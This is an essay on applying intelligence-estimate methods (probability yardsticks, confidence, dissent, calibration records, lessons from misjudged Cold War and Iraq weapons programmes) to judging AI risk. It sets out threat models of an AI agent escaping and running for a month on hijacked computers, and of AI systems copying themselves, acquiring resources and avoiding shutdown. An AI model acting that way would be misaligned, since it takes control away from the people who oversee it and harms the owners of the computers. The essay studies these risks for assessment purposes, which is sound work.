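Even reviewers who had visited every AI developer would have to tell ministers how likely an AI agent was to escape, and ministers could easily misread the answer. Sherman Kent learned this in March 1951, after the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. The estimate called an attack that year a "serious possibility". When the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase stood for, Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds.

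Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. They had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on how likely an invasion was. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder how many of the others had the same fault.

### Tying words to numbers

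Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table matching words to odds. They first gave numbers to eleven phrases, but the evidence in a typical estimate could not support such fine distinctions, so their second version had only five bands. "Probable", for instance, meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible" for important events to which nobody could attach odds, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

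Some colleagues thought this gave language a false precision. Kent called them "poets", but admitted they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses a word. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues.

Official tables came much later. American analysts now follow Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). In Britain, Defence Intelligence developed a probability yardstick in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, published the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

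| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
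| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The two countries use some of the same words differently. American agencies call an event with a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", while British agencies call it a "realistic possibility", so an official who reads both countries' reports on the same danger could think the agencies disagree. The British term also breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", and readers need to know the table to interpret it correctly.

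For catastrophic risk, the main weakness of these scales is that they don't distinguish between very small probabilities. In Britain, a 5 per cent chance and a one in a million chance are both a "remote chance", and the American table goes no lower than 1 per cent. A government would treat those two risks very differently if millions of lives were at stake. Kent also noted that "unlikely" makes a 30 per cent chance of something important sound too reassuring. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. Printing the range beside the word would address both concerns, and for very small risks an analyst could write "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100".

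### Dissent and confidence

An estimate usually opens with its key judgements, a short list of its most important conclusions. Directive 203 tells analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and explain whether a judgement has changed since the last report. They should also name indicators, meaning events that would change the judgement.

The directive also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. If one agency puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and another at 70, a compromise of "roughly even chance" represents neither agency's view. It also hides the most useful fact, that two groups of experts have interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways.

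Analytic confidence is how well the evidence supports a judgement, and analysts state it separately from probability. The judgement that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads deserves high confidence, because nothing anyone learns before the toss is likely to change it. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50 per cent chance of winning, but that judgement deserves low confidence, because news of an injured goalkeeper could change it at once. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information available, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

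Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because "high confidence that an attack is likely" can sound like near certainty. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons was one of those that used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how the intelligence agencies expressed uncertainty.

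People can make the opposite mistake with AI by taking "low confidence" in an estimated 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to mean that the chance is low. Low confidence means that better evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction, which is a good reason to fund more tests.

### Why three likely steps may make an unlikely outcome

Readers have no way to combine judgements expressed only in words. Suppose analysts judge that an AI agent is likely to get onto hijacked servers, likely to last a week if it does, and likely to last a month if it lasts a week. A reader may well conclude that the agent is likely to last a month. On the British scale, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, so the chance of all three steps is between 0.55³ and 0.75³, or about 17 to 42 per cent, which runs from "highly unlikely" to a "realistic possibility". The American scale gives a wider range of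 17 to 51 per cent.

An event becomes more probable when it can happen in several ways. If an agent could get loose in three independent ways, and each is "unlikely" at 25 to 35 per cent, the chance that at least one happens is between 1 − 0.75³ and 1 − 0.65³, or about 58 to 73 per cent, which makes the event "likely". Analysts who combine steps or routes have to do it with numbers and choose the word afterwards.

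### The Canadian record

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. The best-studied exception is a Canadian unit that covers the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts gave each clear forecast a number from 0 to 10 in internal versions of their reports, but removed the numbers from the versions they sent to officials.

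Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit judged what had happened. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Using the overall rate at which the predicted events happened as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240.

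The analysts were somewhat underconfident. Events they rated at 75 per cent happened more often than that, and events they rated at 25 per cent happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this afterwards by moving each estimate further from 50 per cent, for example from 75 to 90 per cent, or from 25 to 10.

The forecasts were impressively accurate, but they looked no more than about a year ahead, and many concerned governments and armed groups that the analysts had followed for years. In one, analysts judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would start a war within six months. The main score also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge or used words such as "could". Counting the vague ones as partly right or unknown raised the score to 0.090, and treating "could" and "might" as 50 per cent raised it to 0.097, so neither omission explains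 the accuracy.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to score. Analysts were again accurate and underconfident. The follow-up found no sign that they had done well mainly because the topics were easy.

### Overconfident officials

Other national security professionals have done much worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries and collected over 60,000 judgements. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored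 by answering 50 per cent to every question. About two-thirds of the officials failed to beat 0.250.

Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. Officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about future events.

The officials also tended to favour whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent, when they should have added up to at most 100. Anyone asking a panel how likely an AI catastrophe is should therefore ask half the members how likely it is that no catastrophe will happen instead.

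The officials in Friedman's surveys answered quickly and alone. The Canadian analysts chose their own forecasts, worked on subjects they knew, and had to defend each judgement to a manager. Friedman suggests that such an organisation may restrain its members' overconfidence, and even overcorrect it. In the 2026 survey, national security professionals gave a median 33 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control. They also answered quickly and individually, so their accuracy is probably closer to that of the officials than to that of the Canadian analysts.

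### The forecasting tournaments

The US intelligence agencies' research arm paid for a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. The best-known team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to give probabilities for events in world politics and update them as news came in. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of the tournament and more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Some people were consistently more accurate than others. Those who knew more about politics, were more open-minded, had training in probability or worked in a team tended to be more accurate.

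*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found that volunteers' confidence roughly matched their accuracy across three years of results. They were overconfident by about 3 percentage points on average, and by more when they were most certain. Friedman reports that events they put at 95 per cent happened about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the officials in his surveys.

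The tournament's training course made forecasters more accurate, although it took only an hour. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for officials who had not read this (lower is better). Both groups would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time, and Friedman did not test whether the effect lasted.

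Nobody has settled whether such forecasters are more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where officials bet on outcomes, had been more accurate than the agencies' written reports. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five analysts estimated the probabilities their wording implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the evidence did not yet support the conclusion. The comparison would have been much easier if the reports had included numerical probabilities, as the Canadian ones did internally.

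### Ranking explanations by the evidence against them

Intelligence agencies also teach methods intended to stop analysts from favouring the explanation they thought of first. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts draw a grid with an explanation at the top of each column and a piece of evidence beside each row. They mark how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then count only the pieces that don't fit. The explanation with the fewest pieces of evidence against it is supposed to be the most likely.

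This method can go wrong. Suppose investigators have five clues about whether a person or an AI agent broke into a server. Four fit an agent very well and one fits badly, so the agent scores −2. The same four are neutral for a person and the fifth fits slightly badly, so the person scores −1. The method favours the person because it ignores the four clues that point to an agent.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half received training in it. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent. The evidence fitted the Acanda about equally well, but only 5 per cent of the region's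 people were Acanda, compared with 30 per cent who were Conda.

The method made almost no difference to the answers. Among analysts who used it, 36 per cent chose the Conda, compared with 33 per cent of those who did not and the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Three of the 25 trained analysts took account of the size of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. The method has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with. In the server break-in, leaving out that step would mean ignoring the fact that people have been behind nearly all such break-ins so far.

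Dhami and colleagues did find some benefits. The trained analysts were more likely to use all 12 facts, and 60 per cent of them checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, against 4 per cent of the others. But only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy.

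Simple arithmetic was more effective than the method at improving the same analysts' accuracy. The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 154 per cent without the method and 177 per cent with it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 per cent, then averaging them across all 50 analysts, removed 61 per cent of the error.

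A method can still be worth using if it makes analysts consider more outcomes. In a small review of real intelligence reports, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that reports using structured techniques covered a wider range of possibilities. But analysts had chosen when to use the techniques, so the topics of the reports may explain part of the difference. RAND recommended controlled experiments.

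### What carries over to AI

Any government body that assesses AI could adopt the language of intelligence estimates right away. It would need a table of terms, separate statements of confidence, and a rule that reports include dissent. Keeping records is nearly as easy. Staff could attach a number and a date to each forecast, as the Canadian analysts did, and ask someone outside the team to judge the outcome.

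MITRE quotes several analysts who object to scoring forecasts. They argue that forecasts are a poor measure of their work, and that the fact that an event did not happen does not show whether the forecast was good. Warnings are especially hard to score, because a good one may lead officials to prevent the event. Scores should be interpreted carefully for these reasons, but the objections are a weak case against keeping them.

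Calibration is harder to carry over to AI risk. Suppose an AI team gives a 5 per cent chance to events that happen 10 per cent of the time. After 20 such forecasts, there is a 39 per cent chance that at most one of the events has happened, and the team will look well calibrated. After 200, about 20 will have happened instead of the expected 10, and the error will be obvious. The Canadian unit produced more than 1,500 usable forecasts in under seven years, but nobody will ever have 200 resolved forecasts about AI catastrophes. A team's record of forecasting next quarter's test scores may be a poor guide to its judgement of something that has never happened.

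The evidence is more useful for spotting bad forecasters. Friedman found overconfidence on almost every subject, about both facts and predictions, so a team that is badly overconfident about ordinary AI developments is probably overconfident about catastrophes too. A team that forecasts ordinary developments well has passed a necessary test but may still be wrong about rare catastrophes.

The closest precedent is nuclear proliferation, where events were also rare and the technology was new. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements in US intelligence estimates. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time, but assessors of AI may not have decades to improve.

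Correcting for past bias could be dangerous. If an AI team copied the adjustment that helped the Canadian unit, it would report a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as zero. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to use the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

Kent also described what analysts did when officials insisted on answers to unanswerable questions. They relabelled the document as assumptions for planning and explained where the evidence ended. On one set of tables about weapons that did not yet exist, they printed a red warning across the figures in case someone separated them from the text. The same treatment would suit some of the more speculative numbers about AI.

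### A sample key judgement

The example below shows how an estimate might express the likelihood that an AI agent will operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission. It uses the British yardstick, and the figures are one reading of the evidence, not any agency's view.

> There is a realistic possibility (40 to just under 50 per cent) that between December 2026 and December 2028 an AI agent will operate for at least a month on computers without their owners' permission. A criminal is more likely to be the cause than an accident at a developer. Analytic confidence is low because developers hold most of the relevant test results, agents are improving quickly, and the intrusions Anthropic has disclosed apparently fell far short of a month. The judgement assumes that open-weight models will continue to trail the best closed models by months. The main alternative is that criminals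 will run the model on rented computers and put only ordinary malicious software on their victims' machines, which would not count. The probability would rise if an agent lasted a week on a test network while a skilled team tried to remove it, or if police found a model running on hijacked servers and choosing its own targets. It would fall if removal teams regularly cleared such agents within a day, or if the open-weight gap grew to two years. One analyst dissents and puts the chance at 65 per cent, because criminals can make many attempts and choose the worst-defended machines.

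An American analyst who agreed with the estimate would still have to change the first line, using "unlikely" for a probability of 42 per cent or "roughly even chance" for 47. The team should therefore also record an exact number, such as 45 per cent, with the date. If it later revises the figure to 30, readers can ask which indicator prompted the change.

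## Why intelligence estimates misjudged new weapons

Analysts can word a probability correctly, state their confidence and record every dissent, and still be badly wrong about a weapon. Declassified documents and later inquiries explain how American analysts misjudged weapons programmes in five cases between 1949 and 2002. They underestimated the programme in three cases and overestimated it in two.

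### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1949 a committee of American agencies judged that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Burr (2009) records that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, although a US Air Force plane over the northern Pacific had already collected radioactive dust from the test.

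Further work made the US forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years, they settled on the later end of that range.

American analysts misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb because they used the American project as a timetable. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director told President Truman that the agency had to project from American, British and Canadian experience. But Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work, while the Americans had begun without knowing this. The Soviet scientists also had a published American history of the project, captured German specialists, and information from spies that saved them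 a year or two. As late as 1950, CIA analysts did not believe that the spying had helped.

Analysts also thought that a shortage of rich uranium ore would hold the Soviet Union back. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and there was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. Analysts compared this with pre-war geological surveys, which showed too little Soviet ore for such a programme, and concluded that the programme was going badly. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

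A State Department official who forwarded the July 1949 estimate explained that it was meant to err on the side of safety because military planners would use it. The official reported proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water, which one kind of reactor needs, but not even a rumour of graphite pure enough for another kind. With heavy water alone, a bomb was impossible before mid-1951. The official added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, a graphite reactor produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

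AI analysts could make the same mistake with advanced chips that the CIA made with uranium ore. They might count a country's chips and calculate how long it will need to match the leading American model. But the country might rent chips abroad, smuggle them, or train its own model on the leading model's answers, and it already knows that such a model is possible. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a short time, which suggests that followers can move quickly. JASON likewise assumed the wrong route to general AI in its 2017 report.

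The decision to have the Air Force fly air filters over the Pacific in 1949 turned out well. Officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted warning of a Soviet nuclear test, even though analysts did not expect one soon. A government can likewise pay to detect a danger from AI before its advisers expect it.

### The missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that it never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA correct the error. But according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts then assumed that the Soviet Union had cut back on bombers to concentrate on missiles.

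In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The estimates that followed were even further from the truth:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles by mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1963: about 400 launchers (CIA director), 700 (Air Force) or 200 (Army and Navy) |
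| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers now, 75–125 by mid-1963 |

In 1961 the Soviet Union actually had four missiles deployed.

Some early figures showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but readers took them as forecasts of how many it would build. Greg Thielmann notes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Defense Department did not begin giving Congress a probable figure alongside the possible one until January 1960. Meanwhile, politicians compared the number the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States firmly planned to build.

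The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces the August 1960 estimate, in which analysts admitted that they could not positively identify a single launch site outside the test range and had no direct evidence of how fast factories were making missiles. They therefore reasoned partly from how useful a large force would be to Soviet leaders. But the Soviet Union's ability to build such a force, and its good reasons to want one, were poor evidence that its leaders had ordered it. In about 1958 they had apparently decided to build only a few of their first missile, which was huge and clumsy, and wait for a better design.

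Estimators concluded that the lack of firm evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. Army intelligence dissented, arguing that "negative indications" were evidence too and that ignoring them led to overestimates. Either side could have been right, depending on how much of the country American cameras had covered. Suppose a large programme would have 40 sites and a small programme one, and analysts consider the two equally likely. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a photograph, a search would miss all 40 only about 13 per cent of the time. Finding nothing should then cut the chance of a large programme from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. If each site has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, finding nothing should cut the chance of a large programme only to 49 per cent.

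The first successful spy satellite flew later that August and photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights over it together. A year later, analysts judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missiles. They sharply cut their estimate of the Soviet long-range missile force in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still put the number at about 50.

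In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird attribute part of the error to self-interest, since the Air Force stood to gain money if the Soviet missile force was thought to be large. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so their lower estimates may have been self-interested too, though even these were too high. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted of mass-producing missiles, and in June 1959 CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. Analysts' assumptions mattered more than their access to evidence. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of the intercontinental force, but they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

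AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate. A chief executive who predicts that the next model will do most office work may believe it, but the prediction also attracts investors. Safety organisations can gain from a high estimate of danger and companies from a low one, so checking their reasoning is better than assuming a figure midway between their estimates is fair. Capability is also still a poor guide to intent, as it was in 1957. A test may show that a model could help a criminal group attack a power grid, but not whether any group wants to or what has stopped it so far.

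### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. President Reagan correctly told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological programme in breach of the treaty. But Western governments did not know how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes working on diseases such as plague. In their 2012 history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

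Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Western officials also had in mind that the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and they could easily suppose that Soviet generals agreed.

Independent scientists did not necessarily do better. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, thought the infected meat was a plausible explanation. In 1992 he was able to take a team to Sverdlovsk. They mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that anthrax had escaped from the compound.

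Meselson was probably right to reject another charge in Reagan's 1984 report, that the Soviet Union and its allies had used poisons known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. He and others examined samples of the yellow spots and found that they were bee droppings. American officials had underestimated one secret biological programme and reported attacks that probably never took place.

After the Cold War, many analysts began to worry that small groups could also make biological weapons, because genetic sequences were public and companies sold DNA by post. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies assess biological threats, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that this view overlooks tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from DNA they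 had ordered, and some commentators thought anyone could now do the same. Vogel interviewed people who did this kind of work and learned that one ingredient, an extract of human cells, was so hard to prepare that experienced laboratories often failed. The Soviet Union had similar trouble with anthrax. It sent written procedures and experienced staff from Sverdlovsk to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, but full-scale production still took years to achieve.

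AI may weaken this barrier, since a model can answer questions at the moment something goes wrong. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested expert virologists on practical laboratory problems from their own specialities. The experts averaged 22 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent on the full test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) examined whether AI also helps people do the work itself. In summer 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus. About 5 per cent of those who could use AI models completed the core tasks, against 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. Vogel's argument held up reasonably well in that trial, but the models are now more than a year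 old, and the trial needs repeating with current ones.

Tacit knowledge gives much less protection against the theft of an AI model than against the theft of instructions for growing anthrax, which a thief still has to learn how to follow. A model's weights are the result of its developers' skill in a form that already works, so the thief mostly needs computers to run the model on.

### Iraq's forgotten method

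In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, a committee of American nuclear analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war, inspectors found a far larger programme than the analysts had known about. The list of bombing targets at the start of the war had included two nuclear sites, but the inspectors found more than 20.

Much of Iraq's effort had gone into calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate the lighter uranium atoms a bomb needs from the heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but largely gave them up soon afterwards because they needed huge amounts of electricity and labour. By the 1980s much of the design information was public, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself, so there were few suspicious imports to notice. Western analysts were mostly watching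 for parts for centrifuges, the efficient modern method. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

Iraq had enriched far less uranium than it needed for a bomb, so it was further from success than the size of its programme suggested. But analysts had overlooked its calutrons because no American engineer would still have chosen such an inefficient way to enrich uranium. Iraq's government cared less about efficiency because it had plenty of oil money and wanted to avoid notice.

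People who assess AI mostly watch the newest models and the largest chip clusters. A criminal might prefer an old open-weight model adapted to one kind of fraud or intrusion, even if it fails nine times in ten. If each attempt costs almost nothing, the criminal can keep trying until one works. Evaluators should therefore also test what patient people can do with cheap, outdated models, especially those that no company can withdraw.

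### Iraq in 2002

The failure to find the calutrons helped cause a later overestimate. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear judgement. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the US invasion of March 2003, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and appeared to have given up its biological programme by 1996.

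The presidential commission that investigated the error, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that the discoveries of 1991 had strongly influenced analysts, who did not want Iraq to fool them again. They expected concealment and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. When Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies thought they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought that unlikely, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him properly.

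Analysts also took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. A search cannot test a belief if any result would be taken to confirm it. During the missile gap, analysts had a good reason to discount what they had not seen, because they had photographed so little of the Soviet Union. By March 2003, inspectors had been back in Iraq for almost four months, visiting suspected sites, and had found no active programme. That should have lowered analysts' confidence somewhat, even though the Iraqi government was uncooperative.

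Analysts could overcorrect in similar ways when assessing AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many people treated the episode as proof that warnings about AI are exaggerated, though it was evidence only about a very weak model. People who failed to foresee the rapid progress since then could make the opposite error and believe every prediction of disaster. Analysts would be safer if they wrote down, before a test, which results would make them more worried and which less. If they cannot name any result that would make them less worried, they are repeating the mistake of 2002.

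### Could a rival team have caught these errors?

By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the CIA of underestimating Soviet missile numbers. The Soviet Union had now built the large missile force that analysts had expected earlier, passing 1,400 launchers in 1971. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the agency of consistently forecasting too few. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three panels of outsiders examine the secret evidence and write their own assessments. The name Team B usually refers to the panel on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

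Pipes's team argued that the CIA was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the other side thinks as one's own does. The team thought Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, whereas the CIA thought they were mainly trying to deter one. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises the team for identifying this habit, and the errors of 1949 show that mirror-imaging was a real danger.

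The team's own assessments were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It described the Soviet economy as large and growing, though a heavy defence burden was already straining it. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this lack of evidence might mean the navy had deployed one in secret. Garthoff concluded that virtually all the team's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

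Pipes later claimed that Soviet documents had vindicated the team on nuclear strategy. The political scientist Richard Betts gave a fairer assessment. He separated two questions that Pipes's team had conflated: how Soviet leaders planned to fight a war if one came, and whether they wanted one. Their plans were clearly offensive, which almost nobody had denied, but there was much more evidence that they were determined to avoid a war than that they wanted one.

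The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the team reflected only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of producing alternatives to the current one. Someone also leaked a one-sided account to the press. A rival team was a sensible idea, but choosing members who already agreed with one another made them likely to replace the CIA's assumptions with their own.

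In 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a better way to compare opposing views on AI. They asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out together why they disagreed. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's views. But the participants did identify nearer events that would change their minds, a kind of test that Team B never offered the CIA. One of the most useful was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

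### What testing can and cannot remove

Anyone can rent a commercial AI model and test it thousands of times, whereas Cold War analysts could not buy a Soviet missile and fire it. Outsiders can repeat a test, change its wording and publish the results. This removes much of the secrecy behind the five errors. In the Bitterfeld case, for example, an analyst with such access could have inspected the reactor instead of arguing about calcium.

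Unreleased models remain secret, however, and testing reveals only the abilities that testers know how to bring out. In 2022, researchers at Google gave their largest language model a set of school mathematics problems, of which it solved 18 per cent. When they put a few worked examples in front of each problem, it solved 57 per cent. An evaluator who had tested the model a month earlier would have reported far too low a figure, even though nobody was hiding anything. This case is closer to that of the Soviet ore deposits than to Soviet deception, except that even the model's owner did not know the ability was there.

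The five cases, three underestimates and two overestimates, are far too few to show whether people who assess AI should lean towards alarm or calm, and historians picked them because they were famous mistakes. A fixed adjustment would not have helped either. Doubling every estimate of danger would have given slightly better results on the Soviet bomb and much worse ones on the missile gap.

### If nobody has seen a month-long agent

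The sample estimate gave a roughly 45 per cent chance that, before December 2028, an AI agent would keep running for a month on other people's computers without permission. It relied partly on open-weight models staying close to the best closed ones. The calutrons are a reason to question that emphasis, since a criminal might be able to run such an agent using a small, old model on ordinary office computers. Defenders who watch only expensive servers would miss that agent.

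Nobody has reported such an agent yet, but analysts should find that reassuring only if defenders would probably have noticed one. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that one has already lasted a month. If defenders would notice 80 per cent of such agents, the lack of reports should cut that estimate to about 2 per cent. If they would notice only 10 per cent, it should fall only to about 9 per cent. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, but a government could measure it by releasing harmless practice agents on volunteer organisations' networks and counting how many their security staff find.

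Officials would also have to tolerate false alarms. The American system for detecting atomic tests had raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes, before the September 1949 alert that came from a bomb.

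## A British estimate of AI-enabled cyberattack, compared with events

Outsiders could check the estimates in those five weapons cases only after governments opened their files or inspectors reached the sites, often many years later. Most official estimates about AI are still secret or too vague to check. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations protect their networks, has published assessments of how AI will change cyberattacks. They use the official British probability yardstick, and enough time has passed to compare two of them with events.

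NCSC analysts use secret intelligence as well as published research and information from companies. The minister who launched the May 2025 assessment called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

### What the analysts expected

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. Analysts judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more damaging, mostly by improving existing methods. They expected it to help most with deceiving people, for instance by writing emails without the usual spelling mistakes, and to help little with moving between machines inside a network. They thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. These judgements assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", an assumption the analysts wanted to keep under review.

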